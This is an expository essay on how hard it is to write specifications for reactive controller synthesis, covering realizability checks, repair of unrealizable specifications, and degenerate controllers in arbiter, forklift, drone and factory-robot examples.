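An engineer can verify a single property of a program and stop there. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* gives the example of Rust, a programming language whose compiler includes a "borrow checker" that guarantees safe programs have no memory errors. The guarantee is useful even though it doesn't cover anything else the program does. Panchekha, who works on formal specifications of web page layout, writes that most programs have many specifications on different levels, and calls a single end-to-end specification an unusual special case.

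A fragment like this is of little use for synthesis. One of the forklift's guarantees requires the motors to stop and the lift to stay idle while the emergency signal is on. An engineer would learn something important by verifying a hand-written controller against that guarantee, but a synthesis tool given only that guarantee could return a controller that never moves the forklift.

The complete specification took much more work than the informal requirements suggest. Maoz and Ringert began with five requirements, including that the forklift should not run into obstacles and should keep delivering cargo. None of the five described the environment, but the specification needed nine assumptions about it, such as that a station does not disappear while the forklift stands still.

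The guarantees must also be compatible. Maoz and Ringert consider adding a rule that the forklift drives forward whenever there is no low obstacle. This conflicts with the emergency stop, so the whole specification becomes unrealizable. A verifier can check the two rules separately, and neither result affects the other.

This comparison is between a modest aim and an ambitious one. A proof that a program makes no memory errors doesn't show that it does its job, and engineers who want to prove the whole behaviour need a complete specification whether they verify the program or synthesize it. Synthesis does remove the option of proving a little with little effort and relying on the programmer for the rest.

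An engineer can partly recover that option by synthesising only part of a system. In the forklift, separate components read the sensors and operate the motors, and the tool produced only the component that selects the forklift's actions. That component still needed a full specification, so the effort saved depends on whether the system has a part with a small, clear set of requirements.

### Unstated common sense

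How much a specification must contain also depends on who or what will carry it out. Smith imagines ordering a refrigerator from an outside supplier, under a contract that has to be precise enough that the customer will be happy with anything that meets it. A contract that required an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, a power consumption of at most 200 watts and a volume of half a cubic metre would still allow a cold plastic bag, or a refrigerator that flings out projectiles when somebody opens the door.

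The same contract is also too strict. A good refrigerator breaks the temperature rule if a customer runs a toaster inside it or unplugs it. In synthesis terms, the contract lacks a guarantee that would rule out the projectiles and an assumption that would rule out the toaster. Smith thinks it is generally impossible to write down everything you want, and says that contracts work because people interpret them against a background of common sense.

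A synthesis tool lacks an engineer's background knowledge. It returns whichever winning strategy its algorithm computes, and a harmful strategy can win as easily as a harmless one. An earlier forklift controller destroyed the lifting mechanism by lifting when the fork was already up. Maoz and Ringert say an engineer writing ordinary code would have understood this danger intuitively.

People's common sense also has limits. The designers of the warning system, for example, did not think of the moon. A programmer who fills a gap may choose something the client would have rejected, in code the client never reads. Synthesis makes the engineer write such decisions down. Once Maoz and Ringert added a guarantee against overlifting, every controller synthesised from the specification had to respect it, provided the monitor recorded the fork's state correctly.

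This answer shows that a critical system should not depend on unstated knowledge, but it does not reduce what the engineer has to write. She also has to think of rules that are easy to forget because they are so obvious that a colleague would not need to be told them. Skeletons and example runs help her only if she recognises the danger when she sees it. The need to state such rules is the best reason to expect that, for controllers of physical machines, specifying for synthesis is harder than specifying for verification.

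### What follows for the total difficulty

The argument does not show that the total difficulty stays the same. Its first two premises show only that validation remains necessary under every method. The other two are needed to show that synthesis saves no other work. But Brooks estimated, but did not measure, how much of the work is essential, and a detailed specification can leave out the method that a synthesis tool supplies.

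The case for growth is better, but whether the total grows depends on how the work was divided before. If an engineer spends 60 per cent of her effort on the specification and 40 per cent on programming, proof and repair, and synthesis removes the 40 per cent, her total effort falls as long as the effort of specification rises by less than two-thirds. If specification already took 80 per cent, a rise of one quarter would cancel the gain. The more of the work one assigns to specification, as Brooks's followers do, the smaller the rise needed for synthesis to increase the total.

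If an engineer who verifies one property spends 10 per cent of her total effort specifying it, synthesis would take her more effort overall only if specifying became more than ten times as much work. A complete specification may well be that much harder to write than a single property. The 10 per cent figure is illustrative, since none of the sceptics measured how much of the effort goes into specification.

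## The view that the difficulty moves to a better place

Some researchers accept that synthesis moves the burden into the specification but think it is easier to deal with there. Kress-Gazit and Torfah see a big advantage in being able to analyse a system early in the design, before anyone has put effort into implementing it. Ehlers and Raman add that nobody has to rebuild the system from scratch when the specification changes.

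This position depends mostly on the realizability check, which finds contradictions before there is a controller to test. But an engineer who learns only that a specification is unrealizable doesn't know what to change, and she can't run it to see what goes wrong, so researchers have developed several ways to find the cause.

### Playing against a counter-strategy

Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the example of a three-floor lift with one button per floor. The lift must answer every call, and it may move up only while some button is on. This specification is realizable, but it becomes unrealizable when a designer adds a guarantee that the lift visits every floor infinitely often.

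To find out why, she can play a game in which she controls the lift and the tool controls the buttons, following its counter-strategy. The lift starts on floor 1 with every button off. She tries to move it to floor 2, but the rule about upward moves forbids this, so it stays on floor 1. The tool keeps the buttons off in every round. She soon sees that the new guarantee requires trips that the old rule forbids when nobody calls the lift. If a specification is realizable, she instead supplies the inputs and watches the synthesised controller respond.

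Sometimes no fixed list of inputs defeats every controller, though such a list would be easier to study than a game. Suppose a controller must guess each input bit before it arrives. For any fixed list of bits, some controller guesses them all correctly, but the environment can still win by waiting for each guess and sending the opposite bit.

Ehlers and Raman call this kind of simulation a "high-effort" approach. The user has to choose every move and keep track of what both sides still have to do, which becomes difficult and error-prone when there are many signals.

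### Finding the guarantees that conflict

An unrealizable core is a set of guarantees that no controller can satisfy together, even without the rest of the specification. It is minimal if the conflict disappears when any one of them is removed. Kress-Gazit and Torfah illustrate this with the arbiter that has an external access signal *a*. Its guarantees are:

- A: every request from client 1 eventually gets a grant.
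- B: every request from client 2 eventually gets a grant.
- C: there are no grants while *a* is off.

A tool can find a minimal core by leaving out one guarantee at a time and repeating the realizability check. Without A, the specification is still unrealizable, because the environment can raise r2 and keep *a* off forever, so the tool discards A. If it then leaves out B, only C remains, and an arbiter can satisfy C by never granting anything, so B has to stay. B is realizable without C, so C has to stay too. The core is B and C. If the tool had started by leaving out B, it would have found A and C instead. The engineer has to resolve both conflicts, since repairing only client 2's guarantee would leave the specification unrealizable.

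Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest weakening A to G(r1 → ((¬a ∨ g2) W g1)) and changing B in the same way. While client 1 waits, access must then be closed or client 2 must have the grant. This makes the specification realizable, but it also newly permits an arbiter that gives client 2 the grant whenever *a* is on and never gives client 1 anything. Such an arbiter satisfies both weakened guarantees because "weak until" does not require g1 ever to become true. The core locates the conflict, but the engineer still has to check that her repair preserves what she wanted.

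### Computing a missing assumption

A tool can also look for an assumption that would make the specification realizable. Chatterjee and colleagues do this in two stages on the game graph. They first remove a minimal set of environment moves. For the arbiter with immediate grants, they remove the move that raises both requests at once, which gives the assumption that the clients never make requests together. They then add fairness conditions to some of the remaining moves. If the environment has infinitely many chances to make such a move, it must make it infinitely often. For the arbiter with the access signal, this gives the assumption that *a* is on infinitely often.

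They also require that the environment be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the controller does. Finding a minimal set of fair moves is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time. For some simpler winning conditions, they can efficiently find a set from which no single move can be dropped. Alur and colleagues object that the method returns an automaton, which users may find hard to understand and which may have no LTL equivalent.

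Their own method produces short formulas from a counter-strategy. They demonstrate it on a controller that receives the signals "request" and "clear" and sends "grant" and "valid". Every request must eventually get a grant, and there may be no grant in the step after a clear or a grant. "Valid" must be off while "clear" is on, and the controller must issue a valid grant infinitely often. The method then works as follows:

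1. The tool computes a counter-strategy. Here the environment keeps "request" and "clear" on forever, which keeps "valid" off and prevents any valid grant.
2. It looks for simple statements that are true of every run of the counter-strategy, such as "from some point on, request is always on".
3. It negates each statement to obtain a candidate assumption, in this case "request is off infinitely often".
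4. It adds the candidate and checks realizability again. The environment still wins here by keeping "clear" on and switching "request" on and off, so the tool repeats the process with the new counter-strategy.

The user sets the depth of the search and chooses which signals the assumptions may mention. One of the solutions in the example combines "request and clear are never on together" with "clear is never on without request". Each condition looks mild, but together they prevent "clear" from ever being on. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that such an assumption may not match what the designer intended.

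They also tested the method on an AMBA bus specification from which they had deleted the assumption that the slave device is ready infinitely often. The tool recovered this assumption from a single five-state counter-strategy. But another of its solutions implied that one of the bus's masters never requests access after the first step. The researchers could easily recognise the right assumption because they had deleted it themselves. An engineer who doesn't know which assumption is missing has to judge the candidates from what she knows about the hardware.

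### When the proposed assumption is false

The lift shows what can happen if she chooses badly. Alur and colleagues' tool proposes two assumptions that would let the lift visit every floor infinitely often:

- Some button is on infinitely often.
- Whenever no button is on, some button is on at the next step.

Both assumptions make the specification realizable, but the second is false of any ordinary building. The lift starts with every button off, so the assumption requires somebody to press one by the second step. If nobody does, the assumption fails, and the controller could ignore every later call and still satisfy the specification. A particular tool might still produce a controller that behaves sensibly, but the proof of correctness would not cover what the lift does once the assumption has failed.

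Alur and colleagues consider the first assumption more reasonable, and it is also much less dangerous if it is false. Under the specification, a button stays on until the lift reaches its floor. An unanswered call therefore makes the assumption true, so the lift must answer it even if nobody presses another button. If everyone leaves for good, the only effect is that the lift stops making trips nobody has requested.

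These proposals are therefore useful as questions for the engineer, but she should not accept one just because it makes the specification realizable. The advantage over a hand-written program is that the assumption is written down. She can check the second assumption against records from a real lift, or run a small monitor that reports two quiet steps in a row. No finite record can refute the first, since somebody may always press a button later. For both, she has to look at the building, because the formula doesn't show how often people use the lift.

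An assumption can also fail because the controller forces the environment to break it, and engineers need separate checks for that.

### Reports on a specification that is already realizable

The methods so far start with a specification that fails the check. Ehlers and Raman also analyse specifications that pass it, using automatic tests that produce a report. The simplest test removes each assumption in turn and checks whether the specification stays realizable. If it does, the assumption may be unnecessary, or the engineer may have made a mistake in the guarantee that was supposed to need it.

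In one example, a robot moves between two corners of a workspace with two doors, and the engineer assumes that each door is open infinitely often. The specification is realizable without these assumptions, so checking realizability cannot distinguish between them. A finer test checks whether an assumption reduces the number of times the robot has to wait on the way to its goal. The assumption about the bottom door helps with both goals, while the one about the top door makes no difference in any controller that the tool would compute. The engineer may conclude that the top door is irrelevant, or she may realize that she forgot to specify the task that requires it.

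Another report lists the starting positions from which the controller cannot win. In one example, an arbiter announces each grant one step ahead, and the engineer wants to forbid two announcements at once. By mistake, she applies the rule only from the second step onwards, so the arbiter may announce two grants in the first step and issue both in the second. She would expect the report to list a start with two announcements. Because it doesn't, she can tell that the rule is wrong, even though the specification is realizable and a tool would have synthesised a controller from it.

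Some of these analyses require many synthesis runs, each taking about as long as the original realizability check. Ehlers and Raman suggest running them overnight. This uses computing time but requires little effort from the engineer, and that effort is what the sceptics worry about.

### What the checks have found in industrial requirements

Engineers have checked the realizability of requirements that other people wrote for real projects, including a NASA flight control system with four redundant computers. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) reports that the component that selects the system's output signals had 17 requirements in English. According to *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (2015), two of these conflicted, and neither the engineers who drafted them nor those who formalised them had noticed. The tool produced a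 counterexample in which two failure signals were on at once. The domain experts resolved the conflict by setting an order of precedence for calculating a gain value.

Programming the component by hand might have exposed the same conflict. But a programmer whose code tests for one failure before the other also sets their order of precedence, perhaps without realising there was a decision to make. Because of the check, the question went to the people who understood the aircraft.

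FRET, NASA's open-source Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, lets engineers who do not write temporal logic run this kind of check. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) explains that users write requirements in a restricted form of English with fields for the scope, condition, component, timing and response. FRET translates them into logic and can export them for model checking or monitoring a running system.

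Mavridou, Katis and colleagues, in *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, demonstrate the check on a liquid mixer with 12 requirements. One requires a valve to open when somebody presses the start button and the liquid is below a certain level. Another requires the same valve to close when somebody presses the emergency button. Each is sensible, but they conflict if both presses happen at once. An engineer could remove the conflict by assuming this never happens, but giving the emergency button priority would be safer.

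The tool makes larger sets of requirements manageable by dividing them into groups that share no outputs. Mavridou and colleagues prove that if the assumptions concern only inputs, the whole set is realizable exactly when every group is. Dividing the requirements reduced the time for one reliable analysis from about 25 minutes to under 7 seconds and narrowed down where the conflicts were.

They applied the method to six of the challenge problems that Lockheed Martin created for evaluating formal methods, two parts of the NASA flight control system and a medical infusion pump:

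| Component | Requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin: autopilot | 13 | unknown |
| Lockheed Martin: finite state machine | 13 | unrealizable |
| Lockheed Martin: effector blender | 5 | unknown |
| Lockheed Martin: neural network | 4 | unknown |
| Lockheed Martin: control loop regulators | 10 | realizable |
| Lockheed Martin: triplex signal monitor | 6 | realizable |
| NASA: flight control computer | 9 | realizable |
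| NASA: output signal selection | 10 | unrealizable |
| Infusion pump manager | 26 | unrealizable |

Three of the nine sets were unrealizable, three were realizable, and three gave no overall result. These figures do not estimate how often industrial requirements conflict, because Mavridou and colleagues left out the Lockheed Martin problems on which their method gave no new information. Earlier work had already shown that the infusion pump's requirements were unrealizable. Still, the results show that requirements can conflict even when engineers have written them carefully.

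The cause was sometimes trivial. One requirement in the NASA output component was listed as a guarantee but mentioned only inputs, which no controller can control. A verdict of unrealizable can also be wrong. Mavridou and colleagues used a fast algorithm that can make this error and a slower one that avoids it. The fast one reported the requirements for the triplex signal monitor as unrealizable, but the slower one found them realizable. Neither algorithm supports guarantees that something eventually happens. Several Lockheed Martin problems also contain nonlinear arithmetic, which the underlying solvers do not fully support.

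*Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a more recent FRET study, covers a robot that helps people get dressed. A check of the robot's requirements found two conflicts, both involving a signal that asks for confirmation when a command is ambiguous or risky. The engineers changed the requirements and repeated the check, but the study does not report the result. It warns that changing one requirement can create conflicts elsewhere. A specification may be easy to edit, but engineers have to recheck it after each change.

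The study also checked each category of requirements separately, which can miss a conflict between two categories that constrain the same output. FRET removes the probabilities from probabilistic requirements before checking them, so it checks different requirements from the ones the engineers wrote.

These cases support the claim that specifications are a good place to find contradictions. They give less support to synthesis itself, because an engineer with a formal specification can use FRET to check that her requirements are realizable and then write the controller by hand.

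### Omissions are harder to find

The main objection to this view is that a realizability check does not detect under-specification. For example, if the engineer had forgotten to specify the liquid mixer's emergency button, the specification might still have passed the check.

Ehlers and Raman's reports partly answer this objection, because some of them reveal missing guarantees. In one example, a robot must reach a target area after every "moveit" signal without hitting an obstacle. The signal may come only after the robot has declared itself ready. The engineer expects the robot to tolerate one movement error, but according to the report it can tolerate five. She forgot to require the robot to declare itself ready infinitely often, so it can avoid its task by never declaring itself ready.

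The same omission also shows up when the engineer fixes an output permanently on or off and checks realizability again. The specification remains realizable with "ready" permanently off, or with any one of the four movement signals permanently off, which suggests that it requires too little of the robot. The engineer still has to notice that the result is odd, but she does not need to have thought of the missing guarantee beforehand.

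The arbiter shows how such a test can fail. Suppose again that the engineer has left out the rule against unrequested grants. If the test fixes g1 off, client 1's requests never get a grant. If it fixes g1 on, mutual exclusion prevents client 2 from ever getting one. The specification becomes unrealizable in both cases, and the same happens with g2. These are the results the engineer would expect from a good specification, yet the arbiter that simply alternates between the clients still satisfies the flawed one.

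Once she notices such an omission, she can add the missing rule and synthesise a new arbiter without rewriting any code. The mistake is easy to correct in the specification, but the checks give her no reason to look for it.

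## Controllers that satisfy their specification in unwanted ways

The arbiter that alternates between its clients regardless of what they request is a degenerate controller, meaning one that satisfies its specification in a way the specification's author would reject on seeing it. The sceptics' argument predicts such controllers, but a forgotten guarantee is only one cause. An engineer can write down every guarantee she wants and still get a controller that breaks them, because the specification allows it to.

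### Missing guarantees

Removing the bus arbiter's three guarantees one at a time leaves three weaker specifications, each with a degenerate controller:

| Guarantee removed | Controller that satisfies the other two |
|---|---|
| Every request eventually gets a grant: G(ri → F gi) | keeps both grants off forever |
| Never both grants at once: G¬(g1 ∧ g2) | copies r1 to g1 and r2 to g2, so both clients get the bus if both ask |
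| No grant without a new request: (¬gi W ri) ∧ G(gi → X(¬gi W ri)) | alternates between g1 and g2 and ignores the requests |

The silent arbiter never issues a grant, so it never issues two at once or one that nobody requested. The copying arbiter grants every request immediately and grants nothing else. The alternating arbiter never raises both grants at once, and no client waits more than one step. If the engineer leaves both mutual exclusion and the rule against unrequested grants out of the specification, an arbiter can keep both grants on forever.

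The silent and copying arbiters need no memory, and the alternating one needs one bit. An arbiter that meets all three guarantees must distinguish at least three situations, such as nobody waiting, client 1 waiting and client 2 waiting. A tool that minimised the number of states would therefore return a degenerate arbiter in all three cases.

Adding the missing guarantee rules out the degenerate controller, but the engineer has to write it correctly. To exclude the alternating arbiter, Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest strengthening G(r1 → F g1) to G(r1 ↔ F g1), and likewise for client 2. No controller can satisfy this formula. If client 1 makes no request at the first step, the formula forbids g1 from then on, but a request at the second step would require g1. A synthesis tool would at least report this mistake.

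*Synthesis of Run-To-Completion Controllers for Discrete Event Systems* (Abd Alrahman, Braberman and colleagues, 2020) describes a less obvious gap. Its example comes from event-based control, in which a controller decides which of its own events may happen next but cannot block the environment's events. A drone has to photograph two locations. It may land only after photographing both or after a critical battery alert, and it must land infinitely often.

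This specification is unrealizable because the environment can send battery alerts without pause, leaving the drone no chance to act. An engineer might therefore assume that at most one low-battery alert and one critical alert come between two movement commands. This makes the specification realizable, but it also allows the drone to take off, hover until its battery runs down, and land. That behavior obeys every rule because completing the survey is only one of two acceptable reasons for landing, and the specification doesn't require the drone to complete it.

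Abd Alrahman and colleagues rule out the hovering drone by changing the assumption instead of adding a guarantee. They assume that battery alerts come only after a movement command, so a drone that just hovers never gets permission to land. This assumption is false in practice, because a real battery also runs down while a drone hovers. They use the example to show how hard such assumptions are to get right.

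Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, include a similar exemption in the forklift's main goal, GF(drop ∨ emergency ∨ obstacle), where "drop" means delivering cargo. A forklift that keeps meeting obstacles therefore never has to deliver anything. They included the exemption on purpose, because a forklift can't deliver cargo along a blocked route, but the formula doesn't distinguish a blocked route from an occasional obstacle.

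### Forcing an assumption to fail

A controller can also satisfy its specification by making an assumption false. Bloem and colleagues give this example for an arbiter with one client:

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

The assumptions are that the client makes infinitely many requests, and that after each request it waits for a grant before making another. The guarantee is that every request gets a grant at the next step. An arbiter that never issues a grant satisfies the whole formula, as the possible cases show:

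1. If the client never makes a request, GF r is false.
2. If it makes a request, no grant follows, so the waiting rule forbids any further request.
3. If the client obeys the waiting rule, it has made only one request, so GF r is false.
4. If it makes another request anyway, it breaks the waiting rule.

Every run violates at least one assumption and therefore satisfies the implication. The obvious arbiter, which turns g on one step after each request, also satisfies the formula, but the formula does not rank it above other controllers that do.

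Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises a team's owners a win, provided no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by working hard or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. GR(1)'s stricter implication excludes the silent arbiter here, but not if the guarantee is to be met "eventually" instead of "at the next step".

D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues (2010), in *Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models*, call such controllers anomalous and define two standards that a controller should meet:

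- A *best effort* controller makes the assumptions impossible to satisfy only in situations where every other correct controller would have done so too.
- An *assumption preserving* controller never makes them impossible to satisfy while the environment, left uncontrolled, could still satisfy them without breaking a safety rule.

The arbiter that withholds every grant fails both standards, because the obvious arbiter is also correct and lets the client keep making requests. The requirement to preserve assumptions is stricter than best effort. In one example, a controller may begin by entering a part of the system from which it can't reach its goals. From there, it can satisfy the specification only by preventing the assumption from holding, so it counts as best effort even though it could have avoided going there.

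D'Ippolito and colleagues' main example is a factory in which a robot arm carries two types of product between an oven, a drill and a press. The arm must keep delivering finished products of both types, on the assumption that raw products of both types keep arriving. To keep the model finite, they let a finished product return as a raw one. A robot that does nothing therefore stops the supply, because no product can return until the robot has finished it. The assumption then fails, so the idle robot satisfies the specification.

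They suggest assuming that every finished product eventually comes back as a raw one. An idle robot can't make this assumption false, so idling no longer frees it from its guarantees. The engineer can make a similar change for the single-client arbiter by replacing GF r with F r ∧ G(g → F r), which means that at least one request comes and that every grant is accompanied or followed by a request. If the arbiter never issues a grant, the client can now satisfy all the assumptions with one request and receive nothing, so the silent arbiter fails its specification.

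Maoz and Ringert encountered the problem on their real robot. An early specification assumed that the station sensor's reading doesn't change while the forklift stands still, and that a forklift that drives forward eventually leaves the station. The synthesised controller drove the forklift forward at a station and, if it was still there one step later, stopped it forever. Because the forklift stood still, the sensor kept reporting the station. This violated the assumption that the forklift would eventually leave, so the specification no longer required the controller to deliver cargo.

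Maoz and Ringert found the explanation because their tool labelled every transition in the controller with the reason for including it. GR(1) synthesis includes a transition because it reaches a goal, makes progress towards one, or prevents an assumption from coming true. A synthesis tool may therefore make an assumption fail as part of its normal procedure. This controller had only 80 states, so they could trace the behaviour by hand. The final controllers had 3,412 and 2,888 states, which made manual inspection impractical.

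A robot can do the same to another robot. In an example by Ehlers and Raman, two robots share a workspace, and the specification for the first assumes that the second will eventually move if the two are next to each other and the first stays where it is. In some positions, the first robot can trap the second, which makes the assumption false.

Ehlers and Raman point out that an engineer may want the controller to force a failure, for example after an input that the assumptions allow but the real environment could never produce. Bloem and colleagues also accept forcing a failure when the environment is a true opponent. But the environment is often the rest of the same system, such as the other clients of a bus. A component can then satisfy its own specification by preventing the others from working as expected, while the system fails.

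### Giving up after an assumption is broken

The environment can also break an assumption without the controller causing it to. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that is correct only if no more than about 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane arrives, the assumption is broken, so the system satisfies its specification whatever it does next and may stop serving all the planes. Ignoring the extra plane or responding a little more slowly would be much better. The system might even be able to serve all 101 planes normally, since they are unlikely to all declare an emergency at the same moment.

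Their other example is the two-client arbiter with immediate grants, which may ignore every later request if the clients break the assumption that they never make requests together. Bloem and colleagues note that a tool may use this freedom to make the circuit smaller. The smallest circuit for this arbiter wires each request to its grant. It keeps working after a double request, but during that step it grants the bus to both clients. One extra gate that keeps g2 off while r1 is on would prevent this. The specification doesn't require the gate, because it makes a difference only when the assumption is false.

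The Lego forklift shows how easily a real environment can break an assumption. In one version, the controller ran about 20 times a second, and the sensors sometimes gave false readings while the robot was moving. Two of these errors had serious effects:

- The sensor reported a station where there was none, and the forklift stopped to drop its cargo. The next reading showed no station. This broke the assumption that the reading doesn't change while the forklift stands still, and the forklift went into an endless loop of stopping.
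- The distance to an obstacle was close to the sensor's threshold, so the reading switched back and forth. This broke the assumption that the robot meets at most two low obstacles between stations. The forklift then drove forward and no longer stopped for obstacles.

The first requirement on Maoz and Ringert's list was that the forklift should not run into obstacles, but it applied only as long as the assumptions held. An engineer who tests such a controller only on inputs that satisfy the assumptions will not see the problem.

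Inspecting a controller can also fail to reveal unwanted behavior. An early specification for a forklift robot assumed that after any turn, the distance sensor would report a clear path at the next step. Maoz and Ringert inspected the controller and were satisfied with it. When they ran it on the robot, the forklift turned in a corner of the room, faced another wall and stopped. The specification had ruled out a second wall, so the controller did not have to handle one.

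### Postponing under "eventually"

The guarantee G(ri → F gi) sets no upper limit on how long a request can wait. However, any arbiter with n states that satisfies the guarantee must answer every request within n steps. If it left a request unanswered for longer, it would enter the same state twice during the wait, and the environment could repeat the inputs between those two visits forever. The grant would then never come, which would violate the guarantee.

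This limit gives little protection, because 20 bits of memory are enough for more than a million states. It helps more that a tool has no particular reason to add a counter that only causes delay. An engineer who cares about the delay has to state a deadline, which can make the specification unrealizable, as "at once" did for the arbiter with two clients.

"Eventually" can cause longer delays when it appears in an assumption. After the forklift had stopped in the corner, the natural repair was to assume only that the sensor eventually reports a clear path after a turn. This was still too strong. The forklift now turned once, stopped and waited for the obstacle to disappear, which was correct because, under the assumption, one turn was enough to clear the path eventually, whatever the forklift did next. In the version that Maoz and Ringert kept, the assumption no longer applies if the forklift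 stops or drives forward, so the forklift can't satisfy its specification by waiting for a wall to move.

The bound of n steps doesn't apply in this case, because the repeated inputs would keep the path blocked forever, which the assumption rules out. A small controller can therefore wait for the rest of the robot's operating life.

### Arbitrary choices among permitted behaviours

Even a good specification usually leaves some choices to the tool, such as which client to serve first when both make requests at the same time. In an arbiter that Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe, the tool also chose the starting values, setting both grants to off. Another synthesis procedure could have chosen different starting values, as long as it didn't turn on both grants.

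The factory robot is a similar case. In a small version of the factory with a single tool, the synthesised controller alternates strictly between products of type A and type B. It waits for a type A product even if a type B product is already there, then waits for a type B product in the same way. This is correct, because the specification requires only that neither type waits forever. But a production manager might object to a robot that stands idle when it could be processing a product.

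Such a controller is degenerate only if the engineer would reject the choice, and often nobody would mind. But she may not know that there was a choice. She may also test one controller, then change an unrelated requirement and synthesise a new one in which that choice is different.

She could settle every open decision in the specification. For example, to minimise the immediate-grant arbiter's unnecessary grants, she could list every situation in which it should issue none. Bloem and colleagues consider this feasible for a small arbiter but tedious and error-prone for larger systems. If the specification has to fix the behaviour in every situation, they write, "it is better to implement the system right away." They prefer to assign a penalty to each unnecessary grant and let the tool minimise the total.

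### When another guarantee does not help

An engineer who discovers a degenerate controller will naturally want to add a guarantee that forbids what it did. Whether this works depends on the cause:

| What the controller does | Cause | Does another guarantee exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Omits or adds behaviour that no guarantee covers | incomplete specification | yes |
| Delays a response for too long | incomplete specification, or an assumption that promises too much | yes, a deadline, unless the controller relies on the assumption |
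| Makes an open choice badly | incomplete specification | yes |
| Forces an assumption to fail | the form "assumptions → guarantees" | no |
| Gives up after an assumption has failed | the form "assumptions → guarantees" | no |

The last two answers hold because a controller that makes the assumptions false in every run satisfies "assumptions → guarantees" for any guarantees, even ones that no controller could meet. However many guarantees the engineer added to the single-client arbiter, the silent version would still be correct. The same is true of the flight control system in every run in which too many planes arrive. GR(1) is a partial exception, because its safety rules apply until the environment breaks a safety assumption.

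Bloem and colleagues make the problem visible by assigning a value to each of the four possible outcomes. Only the order of the values matters. For components that have to work together, they propose a ranking that differs sharply from the one an implication expresses:

| Assumptions | Guarantees | Value under the implication | Value for cooperating components |
|---|---|---|---|
| hold | hold | 1 | 1 |
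| hold | fail | 0 | 0.25 |
| fail | hold | 1 | 0.75 |
| fail | fail | 1 | 0 |

If a specification requires only that the assumptions imply the guarantees, it is fully satisfied even in the worst outcome for the whole system, where the environment breaks the assumptions and the controller breaks the guarantees. An engineer can't simply require both the assumptions and the guarantees to hold, because the environment could then violate the specification by breaking an assumption.

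The form of the specification is only part of the cause, however. The arbiter's silence and the robot's idleness also depend on an assumption that the controller can make false, and both behaviours disappear when the engineer words that assumption differently. A controller that gives up does no harm until an assumption turns out to be false. In this sense, these controllers also result from a mistake in what the engineer specified about the environment. Sceptics usually warn about a different mistake, which is that people forget to say what they want.

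### How often this happens in practice

Most of these controllers come from examples that researchers constructed to make a point. There is little industrial experience to compare them with, since synthesis tools had barely been used outside research when Kress-Gazit and Torfah surveyed the field in 2019. The available evidence shows that degenerate controllers occur in real projects, but not how often.

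The Lego forklift is the best-documented case. During one small project, it stopped forever at a station, stopped in a corner, waited for an obstacle to disappear, got stuck in a loop of stopping after a false reading, and drove on without stopping for obstacles. At the station, the controller itself made an assumption false. The other four behaviours followed from false assumptions about the room or the sensors. None of the five came from a forgotten guarantee, although the overlifting that damaged the forklift did. Maoz and Ringert were looking for difficulties and deliberately published their formulas as they first wrote them, so an experienced team might have had fewer problems.

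In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) compared different ways of specifying progress when a robot's actions can fail. Their software generates GR(1) specifications for supervisors, which choose the robot's next action whenever the previous one succeeds or fails. A supervisor might retry a failed action, try another or end the task safely. Their tests covered a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated delivery robot and a quadcopter that they also flew.

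One formulation, which Conner and colleagues call Fair-Outcome, could lead to controllers that entered a loop from which the robot could no longer reach its goal. This happened when it was combined with a memory of actions that still had to finish. The specifications were realizable, and the controllers satisfied them. Conner and colleagues explain that this can happen if the specification permits an action to fail repeatedly or contains assumptions that some runs violate. Their software now searches each controller for such loops and does not install it if it finds one.

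Only one of the formulations produced usable controllers in all six comparisons with both encodings. Some of the other formulations may have failed because of the limited computing budget rather than because they led to degenerate controllers. Still, inexperience is a less likely explanation here than it was for the forklift's behaviour. A program generated these specifications from descriptions of what each robot could do, and the researchers who designed the program knew the literature on assumptions that a controller can break.

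Tools don't always return a degenerate controller when the specification permits one. The specification for the factory robot allowed it to do nothing, but the controller that D'Ippolito and colleagues show for the small version of the factory processes both types of product. Counting the specifications that permit degenerate controllers would therefore overstate how often tools return them. The risk still extends beyond the failures that engineers notice, because another tool could return a controller that does nothing from the same specification.

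## Whether better synthesis methods can rule out unwanted controllers

Researchers have tried to change synthesis itself so that tools avoid degenerate controllers without needing a longer specification. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem and colleagues propose four aims by which to judge such methods:

- Be correct: meet the guarantees whenever the environment meets the assumptions.
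- Don't be lazy: meet the guarantees as well as possible in as many situations as possible, even after an assumption has failed.
- Never give up: if the environment could prevent success, still succeed whenever it doesn't.
- Cooperate: where possible, allow or help the environment to meet the assumptions.

A lazy controller fails to do something it could have enforced. For example, a flight control system is lazy if it stops when the 101st plane arrives, even though it could serve 101 planes in every case. By contrast, it gives up if it stops because it would fail in the unlikely event that all 101 planes declared an emergency at the same time.

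The implication "assumptions → guarantees" achieves only the first aim. Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches and found none that achieved all four.

### Stopping a controller from defeating its own assumptions

GR(1) already includes one remedy, its strict implication for safety rules. If the specification requires a grant at the next step, strict implication excludes the silent arbiter, because the arbiter breaks that guarantee before the client has broken any assumption.

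If the grant only has to come eventually, the silent arbiter again satisfies the specification, because no finite run can violate the guarantee. The strict implication requires no extra work from the engineer, but it makes some specifications unrealizable that are realizable under the plain implication.

A check on the specification itself detects the problem in both versions. Maoz and Ringert report that Klein and Pnueli call an environment well-separated if the controller cannot force it to violate its assumptions. Conner and colleagues describe a tool that tests this by keeping the assumptions and replacing all the guarantees with one that is impossible to meet. The controller can then win only by making an assumption fail. If it can do so from any situation the environment can reach, the specification is not well-separated.

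The single-client arbiter fails this test because a controller can win just by withholding grants. It passes if the assumption is reworded as F r ∧ G(g → F r).

*Spectra* (2019), which presents a specification language and tools for GR(1), says that specifications that fail this test are common. Its tools can also show how the controller forces the failure and which minimal set of assumptions is responsible, but the engineer still has to repair the specification. In Conner and colleagues' coffee-maker tests, the check took well under one per cent of the total time.

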